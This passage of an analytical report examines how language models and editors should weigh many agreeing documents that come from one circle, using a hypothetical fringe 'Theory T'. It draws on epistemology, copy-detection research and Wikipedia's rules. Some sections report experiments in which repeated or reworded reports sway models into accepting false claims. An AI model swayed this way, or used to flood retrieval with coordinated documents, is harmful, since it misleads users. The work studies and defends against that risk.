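| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Identical copies of a report strongly influenced the small models, but the increases in acceptance for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant. Gemini Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. Gemini Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, which is closer to the documents on Theory T. Resisting exact copies may therefore give a model little protection against a group whose members each write their own papers. However, the reports in this test all agreed, whereas Theory T has a critic.

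Additional copies did not always make the models more likely to accept a claim. With ten copies, Llama's acceptance rate fell to 44% and phi4's to 50%. Llama accepted no false claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, yet Schuster and colleagues swayed the same small Llama model, among others, by repeating one user's table. Judging a single claim and choosing between two are different tasks, so percentages from one experiment may not hold in another, even for the same model.

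Gemini Pro's 0% in the last column is an overreaction. Three copies of one report should be about as convincing as that report alone, which Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. A system that labelled the documents on Theory T as the work of one circle might lead a model to reject the theory outright, even if it were sound.

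Newer models can do much better when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and stated how strongly each source's reports depended on one another, which let the researchers calculate the correct answer exactly. At a moderate level of dependence, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna at 0.67. When the three reports were fully dependent and worth only one, Haiku still weighted them at 2.9. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

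Telling a model to count each source only once can also do harm. When the reports were independent, this instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and ignored useful evidence. The same could happen if the founder's seven preprints described seven separate experiments.

Overcounting is therefore not inevitable in language models, and results from small open models may overstate the problem for the best commercial ones. But Shao and colleagues stated in the prompt how much the sources depended on one another, and search results do not include this information. To weigh the documents on Theory T as accurately, a model would have to infer it from names, affiliations and citations.

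## Why agreement within one circle is weak evidence

The eleven documents in favour of Theory T give the same, internally consistent account. A reader or a language model may take this as a sign that T is correct. How strongly the agreement supports T depends on how it came about.

### Many consistent stories, at most one true

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified if it fits well with a person's other beliefs. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two old objections to it. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it can't show whether they match the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, we can conceive of other sets that are equally coherent but contradict the first. At most one of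 them can be true, and coherence doesn't show which.

Suppose Theory T predicts that gravity is slightly weaker near a spinning body. The founder could change "weaker" to "stronger", adjust the equations, and have a second theory as tidy as the first. Choosing between them would require a measurement. Similarly, the ten viXra papers on the fine structure constant derive it from different starting points, so deriving the constant is weak evidence that any one starting point is right.

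Most coherentists accept that coherence alone is not enough, and give a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations. In physics, that means experimental results, which T lacks.

Adding to a theory can make it more coherent but less probable, as Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994. Olsson's entry illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin". But the three statements together can't be more probable than the first two, because the third could also be wrong. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this argument leaves out the evidence for the third statement. If another informant reports that Tweety is a penguin, the three statements together may become more probable than the first two were before the report. Their reply does little to help a founder who adds a hidden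 field to T to explain an awkward result, because no other informant has reported the field.

### When agreement does count

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. Their agreement is powerful evidence because there are many false stories a mistaken witness could tell, and two mistaken witnesses would rarely tell the same one.

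The effect is easy to calculate with odds. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For independent reports, the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

Suppose one of 100 people, including John, stole a wallet. With no other evidence, the odds that John did it are 1 to 99. Each of two witnesses names the thief correctly half the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 people at random. If John is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, the probability is 1/2 × 1/99, or 1/198. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99. When the first witness names John, the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. When the second independently names him too, they rise to 99 to 1, or 99%.

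If the second witness merely repeated what the first one said, the probability would stay at 50%. Agreement would also be worthless if both witnesses picked names at random, because each report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1. Laurence BonJour disputed the second point in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses could establish a story even if none of them had any initial credibility. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof uses the standard definition of independence, which says that once we know whether the claim is true, one report doesn't change the probability of another. Huemer has since changed his mind because he thinks a weaker definition is closer to what people mean by independence.

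A more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Bovens and Hartmann proved this in 2003 with two sets of three statements. The first set is more probable than the second when the witnesses are less reliable, but less probable when they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, that set is the less probable one at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who make the same claim.

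Critics of these proofs question the definition of independence or what the comparison holds constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites computer simulations in which higher coherence usually went with higher probability, for almost all established measures of coherence. Coherence is therefore a useful hint when the sources are independent. But a system can't work out how probable T is from how well its documents fit together unless it also has some information about who wrote them.

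### A follower who would agree anyway

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between rival experts, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. His main example against simple counting is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose an expert X believes a hypothesis H, and a second expert Y agrees. The likelihood ratio of the two opinions together is the product of two fractions:

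what X's opinion is worth = P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

what Y's agreement adds = P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

A person who blindly follows X is certain to agree with X whether hypothesis H is true or false. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the agreement adds no support for H. Less obedient followers can be just as uninformative. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when H is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

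Goldman describes two ways Y could meet this condition. Y could reach the conclusion separately, for instance through another experiment, or Y could start with X's reasons, consider objections that X had overlooked, and agree only after answering them. So an associate of T's founder who reworked the equations, and would have reported any error, could provide real support.

However, the founder edits the journal in which the associates publish. If the journal would never print a paper against T, any paper it printed about T would be favourable whether or not T was true. The papers' conclusions would then be almost no evidence for T, even if the associates had privately checked the theory carefully.

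A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members form their opinions more independently. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to believe scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's reason. He argues that the principle behind it, which he calls the non-independence principle, is not true in general. He says Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples meant to make the principle plausible unconvincing. He adds that rejecting the principle affects how people should treat rumours, another of Goldman's examples. The two fractions follow from the rules of probability, so they hold whoever is right about the principle, but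 they don't show how often real followers are as undiscriminating as the guru's.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses a logic exam to explain a related objection that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. Chad copies his answer from Beth, who is good at logic. If he first checks the answer, or at least considers whether Beth is reliable, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he copies blindly, his opinion is worthless as evidence, but Lackey thinks his irrationality is enough to explain why, and concludes that we don't need a general principle about dependent opinions.

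Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people can tell a chicken's sex by the way it struts. The method is 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies it. If they all look at one chicken and judge it to be male, an onlooker should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if only one of them had looked. Even if they have never met, their opinions are dependent because they use the same method.

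On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This also covers Lackey's cases. Chad's decision to copy Beth's answer is informative if nobody knew in advance whether he would consider her reliable, but it adds nothing if people already knew that he trusts her and would copy her.

By this test, the web page that summarises T's papers adds nothing if its author would have repeated whatever the papers concluded. Ten admirers who each asked the same chatbot to check T's derivation would add little more evidence than one. The test also applies to critics. Ten physicists who rejected T because of the same published calculation would all be wrong if that calculation contained a mistake.

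Barnett also calculates how likely a shared answer is to be right when Beth and Chad are each right 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. If Chad always copies Beth, the probability stays at 83%. If they work independently, both are right with probability 25/36 and both are wrong with probability 1/36, so an answer they agree on is right 25 times out of 26, or about 96% of the time. The probability can be higher still if they tend to make different mistakes, and it reaches 100% if they never make the same one. Support for T from a scientist who uses very different methods and often disagrees with the founder could therefore be stronger evidence than support from an ordinary independent reader.

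### Theories that absorb every objection

The physicist's critical post is the only document that could lower the odds that T is true. Philosophers call a theory self-sealing when it comes with a ready explanation for all such criticism. In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman (2011) distinguish defences built into a theory from arguments its defenders bring in from outside. Dismissing a failed experiment by questioning the experimenter's motives would be an outside argument if T's founder did it. A claim within T that the effect disappears when sceptics are present would be a built-in defence.

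A theory's defender can also switch between a bold version and a modest one. Nicholas Shackel named this the "Motte and Bailey" in 2005, after a medieval castle with a strong tower (the motte) beside a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard (the bailey). T's founder might claim that T replaces general relativity and then, under criticism, say that it only describes general relativity in new words. The founder can then accuse critics of the bold version of misrepresenting the theory. An AI system that retrieves both versions should not count arguments for the modest one as support for the bold one.

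Founders sometimes treat rejection itself as confirmation, on the grounds that the establishment always attacks new ideas. Probability theory rules out counting both acceptance and rejection in a theory's favour:

P(T) = P(accept) × P(T, if physicists accept it) + P(reject) × P(T, if physicists reject it)

The probability of T before the physicists respond is a weighted average of its probability if they accept it and its probability if they reject it. So if acceptance would raise the probability of T, rejection must lower it.

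The founder may have a better argument, which is that physicists reject every outsider's theory without reading it. If so, they are as likely to reject a true theory as a false one, and the physicist's rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. This removes a piece of evidence against the theory but adds none in its favour. A system can partly check the founder's claim by seeing whether the physicist's post discusses what the preprints say.

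Scientists also defend good theories against awkward results. In the 1840s, the orbit of Uranus did not match predictions based on Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Observers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Other people could check Le Verrier's idea, and it could have turned out to be wrong. But the claim that the establishment always attacks new ideas predicts nothing that could distinguish a true theory from a false one.

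A self-sealing theory may still be true. Its defences only ensure that surviving criticism is no achievement, since the theory would have survived anyway.

### The odds for Theory T

We can use the odds rule to show how much the strength of the evidence for T depends on whether its supporters are independent. For illustration, we can assume that the prior odds that T is true are 1 to 999 and that each supporting document has a likelihood ratio of 3.

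If the eleven documents were independent, the posterior odds would be

1/999 × 3¹¹ = 177,147/999 ≈ 177

or 177 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.4%. If all eleven rest on the founder's judgement, the joint likelihood ratio is 3, the same as for one document:

1/999 × 3 = 1/333

This is a probability of about 0.3%. An AI system that treats the authors as independent could raise it to 99.4%, even if it quotes every document accurately.

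The physicist's post also matters far more in the second case. If its likelihood ratio is 1/3, it would lower the odds from 177:1 to 59:1 with eleven independent supporters, and T would still look almost certain. With one effective supporter, it would cancel the support and return the odds to 1:999.

A different prior changes the probabilities but still leaves a large gap between dependent and independent documents. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the dependent documents would give T a probability of 25%, while independent ones would make it practically certain. The likelihood ratio of 3 may also be too high. Founders nearly always endorse their own theories, so the endorsement alone should have a ratio close to 1.

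The calculation also treats documents only as testimony, but a preprint contains arguments too. If a competent reader worked through the founder's derivation and found a fatal error, or a computer confirmed every step, that result could easily outweigh all eleven endorsements.

### The effective number of sources

Most circles are somewhere between eleven independent voices and one. A standard formula estimates how many independent sources a partly dependent set is worth:

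effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of documents, and r is the average correlation between them, from 0 for independent documents to 1 for complete dependence. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. If eleven thermometers have independent errors of similar size, the variance of their average is 1/11 of the variance of a single reading. If their errors have a correlation of r, it falls only to (1 + 10r)/11 of the single-reading variance. The effective number is the number of independent thermometers whose average would have the same variance.

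For T's eleven documents with r = 0.9, the formula gives 11 ÷ 10, or 1.1 effective sources. The odds in the table are the prior odds, still 1 to 999, multiplied by 3 raised to the effective number of sources.

| Correlation r | Effective number of sources | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 177,147 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 421 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 2.75 | 20.5 | 2.0% |
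| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3% |

Using the effective number as an exponent is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes averages of measurements and the likelihood ratios of dependent documents may not combine in the same way. An exact calculation would need Goldman's second fraction for every document, given all the documents before it. A single value of r also can't reflect that the founder's seven preprints probably depend more on one another than on the associates' papers.

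Even so, a little dependence has a large effect. In the table, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the probability of T from 99.4% to 30%. A system that is unsure how closely the authors are connected should therefore be cautious about very high probabilities.

The formula also limits what a founder can gain by writing more. The effective number of documents can't exceed 1/r, however many there are, and 1/r is 1.11 when r is 0.9. Under the rule of thumb, any number of additional preprints would raise the odds on T by only about 1%, whereas one favourable report from an independent source would triple them.

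### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

The formula needs a value for r, but search results don't provide one. Database researchers have a similar problem when they combine facts from many websites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false stories that spread across websites, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Truth discovery is the field that tries to recover the facts from such conflicting sources.

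*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for inferring, from sources' claims alone, whether one source copied another. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom on a particular mistake. When two sources share several mistakes, one has probably copied from the other.

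In their main test, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources made mistakes 20% of the time, that each question had 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copied 80% of its answers. With these values, their equations give the following probabilities for one question.

| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
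| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | Divided by 5 |

The researchers began with a 20% probability that any two sources were dependent, or odds of 1 to 4. One shared mistake raises those odds to 100 to 1, while ten shared true answers raise them only to about 1.5 to 1.

Identifying shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are true, and working that out requires knowing which sources copied. The method therefore alternates between the two. It estimates which sources depend on each other, gives likely copies less weight in a vote on each answer, and uses the winning answers to improve its estimate of who copied.

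The paper's example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is entirely correct. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added some errors, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. After one round, the method estimated an 87% probability of dependence between the first two sources because they agreed on three employers. Once it identified those three answers as true, that estimate fell to 18%, while the estimates for the three dependent sources stayed high. The method then got four employers right, and it got all five when it also gave more weight to sources that seemed accurate.

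The method gives dependent sources less weight but still counts them, since a copier may contribute something new. Each source's weight is the probability that it provided its answer independently of the sources already counted. If three sources agree, each pair has a 40% probability of dependence, and a copier copies 80% of its answers, the weights are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of about 2.1 votes. If the eleven documents on T were all certain to depend on one another and had copied 90% of their claims, the same rule would count them as 1.11 votes, close to the 1.1 from the correlation formula.

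Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, then checked the author lists it chose against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. Also weighing the stores by accuracy gave 87%, and treating similar author lists as partial support for each other gave 89%. Popularity among copiers was a poor guide to accuracy, since a simple vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58% of the books.

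In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that weighted sources by accuracy without checking for copying were less accurate than a simple vote. Copiers confirm one another's answers, so these methods rate them as reliable and give them even more weight. An AI system could make the same mistake if it scored T's documents by how well they agreed with the other documents it had retrieved.

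The researchers also simulated groups that deliberately spread a false answer among 25 ordinary sources. When every member copied everything from one unreliable source, even 1,000 members could not make a single false answer win. But four members were enough when the source they copied was correct about everything else and they copied only 80% of its other answers. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to make five false answers win. Papers on T might resemble the group of four if they were accurate about textbook physics, differed in their details and shared one wrong claim.

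The method is also harder to apply to a theory like T, because it compares many answers to the same factual questions, whereas T's central claims appear only in the circle's own documents and nobody knows whether they are true. A system would have to look for smaller shared mistakes, such as a misquoted measurement, a slip in an equation or a wrong page number in a reference. These would suggest that the associates had copied from the founder without checking. Citations can also provide clues. A lack of shared mistakes would not show that the associates were independent, because they could have accepted the founder's conclusions and explained them in their own words.

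## Rules that editors and AI developers have written for fringe claims

A model that reads the documents on Theory T has to work out which sources depend on which others. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have the same problem because people often try to promote their own theories there. Over the years, the editors have written rules for handling it. AI developers have also written rules for their models, though they treat expert consensus differently.

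### Wikipedia's guideline as a procedure

The main rules are in Wikipedia's guideline on fringe theories, which CAPipedia reproduces. Editors may make occasional exceptions to it, and three stricter policies override it. These require a neutral point of view, require a published source for anything readers might challenge, and forbid original research, meaning editors' own analysis.

Editors first ask whether an idea departs significantly from the prevailing view in its field. They normally judge this by what scholars in that field think and give little weight to scholars from other fields. Theory T meets this test because it contradicts textbook physics.

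They then look for independent sources, ones "outside the sourcing ecosystem of the fringe theory itself". A theory gets its own article only if such sources, and not just its inventors and promoters, have discussed it in some depth. Press coverage may not be enough, since even reputable newspapers have published credulous profiles of fringe theorists and light-hearted pieces on slow news days.

Editors also leave out any point that no independent source has discussed. This is part of due weight, the rule that a view gets space in proportion to its support in reliable independent sources. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales explained the rule in a 2003 mailing-list post. He wrote that editors can easily find a majority view in standard reference texts and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. He added that a view held by only an extremely small minority doesn't belong on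 Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

The test for articles on mainstream subjects is stricter. Editors may mention a fringe theory there only if independent sources connect it to the subject in a serious and prominent way, and even then they can leave it out. One of the guideline's examples is autodynamics, a fringe alternative to special relativity. No reliable source on special relativity mentions autodynamics, so the special relativity article shouldn't either, even as a link at the bottom. The autodynamics article does link to special relativity.

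Experts rarely write journal articles about obscure theories, so editors accept criticism of them from lower-grade sources, a rule they call "parity of sources". If a theory comes mainly from amateurs and self-published texts, criticism of it can come from a reliable website instead of a peer-reviewed journal. Without this rule, a theory that never appeared in journals could escape criticism. When editors name only one critic of a theory, they also try not to imply that everyone else supports it.

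Wikipedia's verifiability policy also generally bars editors from citing blogs, personal websites and self-published books. Editors can cite an established expert's self-published work if independent publications have already carried that expert's work in the same field, but never as a source on another living person. They can also cite self-published material for information about its author, as long as it makes no exceptional claim, is not unduly self-serving, and is not the main basis of the article.

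An exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. Editors are especially careful with a claim that contradicts the prevailing view, has no mainstream coverage, or has only self-published support. They are also wary when a theory's supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

The odds rule shows why the number and quality of the sources both matter. If the prior odds that T is true are 1 to 999 and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3, it takes seven reports to make T more likely than not. If each has a ratio of 32, two are enough.

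The policy also bars editors from citing Wikipedia itself, websites that copy it, or publications that rely on it, because an article could then become evidence for its own claims. AI systems that search the web could use a similar rule for AI-written summaries of a founder's papers.

### Three kinds of unorthodox science

Editors also have to decide what to call a theory. The guideline distinguishes three categories.

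| Category | Typical features | What editors may write |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoscience | Claims to be science but is obviously bogus, such as a perpetual motion machine, or scientists generally consider it pseudoscience, such as astrology | That it is pseudoscience |
| Questionable science | Has a substantial following and critics who call it pseudoscience, while scholars still debate it | What the critics say, but not that it is unambiguously pseudoscience |
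| Alternative theoretical formulation | Comes from within the scientific community and usually adjusts theory at the frontier or tries to explain puzzling evidence | How it relates to the mainstream view, but not that it is pseudoscience |

Theory T doesn't fit well into any of them. It has no substantial following, scholars aren't debating it, and it didn't come from within the scientific community. But nobody has shown that it is bogus either.

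Another of the guideline's rules suits T better. If editors can't find a reliable source on how experts regard an idea, they assume that experts have neither considered nor accepted it. They must not call it rejected or pseudoscientific without a source for that. This is close to calling T unvalidated, without presenting it as established or dismissing it.

Wikipedia's editors have disagreed about whether alternative formulations are fringe theories. *Fringe theories/Archive 23*, from Wikipedia's fringe theories talk page, records a 2016 discussion in which one editor proposed limiting the word "fringe" to ideas that are obviously bogus. Eight editors voted against the proposal and two voted for it, including the one who made it. Several opponents feared that promoters would use the narrower wording to argue that their own theories were exempt.

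During the vote, another editor asked which explanation of zebras' stripes was the mainstream one, since reliable sources supported five, including camouflage and protection from flies. An opponent of the change replied that rival theories aren't fringe if they rest on well-established evidence. That answer works for zebras, but an AI system applying it would have to assess the evidence for each theory, which it can't do by counting supporters.

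### What counts as independent

The same archive contains a May 2016 dispute over whether sources were independent. Editors were discussing whether to delete the article on NUCCA, a chiropractic technique for the upper neck. One editor accepted books by chiropractors as independent because their publishers, including Lippincott Williams & Wilkins, had no ties to the chiropractic industry. Another replied that two of the authors were chiropractors and therefore not independent. A third asked on the talk page which of them was right, and nobody answered there.

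Wikipedia editors can reasonably disagree about whether a source is independent, because they use the word "source" for four things: the work, its author, the publication it appeared in and the publisher. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, all four can affect reliability, but the policy doesn't rank them. Wikipedia's page on independent sources describes an independent source as one with no vested interest in the topic. A chiropractor writing about chiropractic may have such an interest even if the publisher doesn't.

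Goldman's question about whether a second opinion adds anything helps in judging a publisher's approval. Suppose one of T's associates published a book about T with a university press. The book would be better evidence than a paper in the founder's journal if the press had sent the manuscript to physicists and would have rejected it over a fatal error, but it would add almost nothing if the press had only considered whether it would sell. A publisher's name alone doesn't show which of these happened.

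Some Wikipedia editors have treated a small group of supporters as a sign that a subject is fringe. In *Fringe theories/Noticeboard/Archive 51*, one editor considered the methods of deprogrammers, who try to talk people out of cults, to be fringe because they came almost entirely from a small group of psychologists. The editor thought that psychologists in general had reached no consensus for or against these methods. As with a self-referential framework, the editor was judging where the support came from, without assuming that the methods were wrong.

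### Theory T under Wikipedia's rules

The table applies the rules to the twelve documents on Theory T, assuming for the moment that T has its own article.

| Documents | Use in an article on T | Use in an article on gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 preprints by the founder | To describe what T claims, in the founder's name, where independent sources have discussed those claims | None |
| 3 papers in the founder's journal | To show what the associates believe | None |
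| 1 web page summarising the papers | None, unless its author is an established expert | None |
| 1 critical post by a physicist | To report the objections to T, if the physicist has already published in the field | None, because the article doesn't mention T |

In practice T would have no article, because one blog post isn't significant coverage. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia, which can omit a subject, but an AI system that receives a name query has to reply. It could follow the rules for articles on fringe theories, under which editors describe an idea clearly and objectively, then direct readers to more accepted ideas, without rebutting each point in turn.

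The system would have to relax the rule against including points that no independent source has discussed. Otherwise, it could describe only the parts of T that the physicist criticised.

The rules apply to topic queries almost unchanged. If a user asks what causes gravity, the system can search textbooks and review articles on gravity for T's name. If the name appears only in the circle's own documents, the system leaves T out of its answer. This search starts from the subject, so posting more preprints online doesn't help the founder.

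Wikipedia would leave out a correct theory in the same way until someone outside the circle wrote about it. Its editors accept this drawback. They don't try to predict which ideas will succeed, and they change an article once an idea's status changes. They can work this way because other people are responsible for discovering and testing new ideas.

### How Wikipedia became stricter

Wikipedia's neutrality policy once gave fringe views more room. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, quotes a version that he drafted in January 2002. It required articles to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The current wording covers only significant views that reliable sources have published. Sanger objects to the change because he thinks Wikipedia should not take sides.

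Taken literally, the 2002 wording would stop an article on the Earth's interior from implying that Cyrus Teed's hollow Earth theory was wrong. But Sanger's complaint has some merit, because the current wording gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable.

In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson compared versions of articles on fringe subjects from different years to examine how the change happened. Early versions often treated fringe views as respectable, or as one side of an open controversy. Later versions were much more likely to identify them as fringe and to debunk them.

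Steinsson also traced disputes between editors. At first the rules were ambiguous enough for both supporters and critics of fringe content to cite them. The critics won important early disputes over what the rules meant, which strengthened their interpretation. Many supporters then gave up and left, and other editors forced some out. The remaining editors were more likely to agree with the critics, so the next dispute was easier for the critics to win.

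This is a qualitative study of one encyclopedia, and it can't show that every excluded theory deserved exclusion. The same process could drive out supporters of a sound but unpopular idea. Still, the study suggests that Wikipedia's present treatment of fringe theories depends on both the wording of its rules and who interprets them. An AI developer who copied the guideline into a model's instructions would not automatically get the editors' interpretation of it.

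### False balance and preprint moderation

Broadcasters face a simpler version of the due-weight problem, because two guests given equal time seem equally credible. The BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, called this "false balance" in its 2011 policy on science reporting. When scientists agree, giving an opposing view too much weight can make the issue look more controversial than it is. The policy lets reporters include the opposing view if they make clear how credible it is. An AI answer would create false balance if it gave general relativity and Theory T paragraphs of equal length.

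The preprint server arXiv decides only whether to host a paper, not how much attention it deserves. New authors usually need an endorsement from an established author in the field. Volunteer moderators with relevant expertise then check whether the submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, and they can reject it or move it to another category. This is not peer review, and moderators don't normally check whether the results are correct.

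Software does part of the screening by comparing a paper's text with earlier papers to suggest a subject category and find copied passages. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, has described how such software can also pick out papers whose wording is statistically unusual for their field. These often include papers by outsiders.

Unusual wording gives a moderator reason to look more closely at a paper, but it is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. The test measures how much a paper resembles others, so it disadvantages a mathematician who writes a correct proof in private notation. A founder can also make the test easier to pass by asking a language model to rewrite a paper in the field's usual style. An AI system should therefore treat a paper's presence on arXiv as a sign that it was briefly screened, not as support for its conclusions.

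### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for models as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026 that groups the rules under five values: honesty and transparency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

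A more specific update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This matters for name queries because a user who asks "Why does Theory T explain gravity better than relativity?" has already assumed that it does. An answer that only listed T's advantages would accept that assumption.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a user-level rule, which means users can override it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described most of the Spec's contents as guidelines that users and developers could override. On Wikipedia, by contrast, editors can't agree to suspend neutrality for one article.

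This flexibility has legitimate uses, such as helping a student argue one side of a debate. But it also lets someone build a chatbot that presents a fringe theory as fact. Collins and colleagues did this as an experiment by telling GPT-5.1 to treat viXra papers as authoritative. People who use such a chatbot may not know its instructions.

The October 2026 rewrite probably didn't change OpenAI's basic approach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples about fringe theories could have the same problem if they use easy cases such as the flat Earth, which overwhelming evidence contradicts, rather than hard ones such as T, which nobody has tested.

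Anthropic gives its model more room to disagree with authorities. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026 version), which describes how Claude should behave, asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to" and engage critically with speculative ideas. But where the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly.

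Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* are instructions for the people Google pays to judge search results. Google uses their ratings to evaluate changes to its ranking systems, but a rating doesn't directly move a page up or down. Raters look for independent information about a website and its authors, and are sceptical of the site's claims about itself. They give the lowest rating to harmful pages that contradict well-established expert consensus.

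That last rule would apply to a page that recommends a dangerous cancer treatment, but probably not to Theory T, because a wrong theory of gravity is unlikely to hurt anyone. The reputation check is more relevant. A rater who looked for outside opinions on the founder's journal would find almost nothing, although the same could be true of a new journal that publishes sound work.

The documents differ most on what to do when the evidence seems to contradict the experts. A Wikipedia editor who finds a proof of T can't use it until a reliable source has published it, because Wikipedia bans original research. Google's raters defer to a well-established consensus when a page could cause harm. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude could work through the proof and report that it seems correct, whatever physicists or official bodies think of T.

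The freedom to disagree with experts helps if the model can check the proof, because it could then recognise a sound result that everyone else had ignored. But if its "good reason" is only that eleven documents agree, the same freedom could lead it to side with the circle against the experts. It is therefore more important for a model with this freedom to recognise when sources depend on each other.

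### Written rules and actual behaviour

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI acknowledged that its models at the time did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic warned in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, even though the company uses the document in training.

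Developers can measure this gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to see how well its models follow the Spec. To cover self-referential frameworks, such tests would need cases like Theory T, in which every retrieved document is on topic and most share an origin.

Instructions alone may not be enough. When Schuster and colleagues told models to ignore repetition, the bias weakened but did not disappear. An instruction to give views due weight might also work only partly.

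### Which steps a machine can follow

Part of a Wikipedia editor's work is looking things up, which software can do quickly. Other parts require judgement, and editors often argue before reaching a decision.

| Step | What software can look up | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the prevailing view | What textbooks and review articles contain | Whether the difference is significant |
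| Independence | Shared authors, employers and journal editors | Whether an author with ties to the circle could have reached another verdict |
| Mention in mainstream articles | Whether sources on the subject name the theory | Whether they discuss it seriously or only in passing |
| Self-published criticism | The critic's earlier publications | Whether the critic is an expert on this question |
| Exceptional claims | How many separate sources support the claim | Whether the claim is exceptional and the sources are good enough |

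For Theory T, a system could use the lookups alone to link ten of the documents to the founder and find that no textbook mentions T. It could then discount those ten without deciding whether T is true. Matching authors by name can lead to errors, though, because two authors may share a name and a founder may publish under several.

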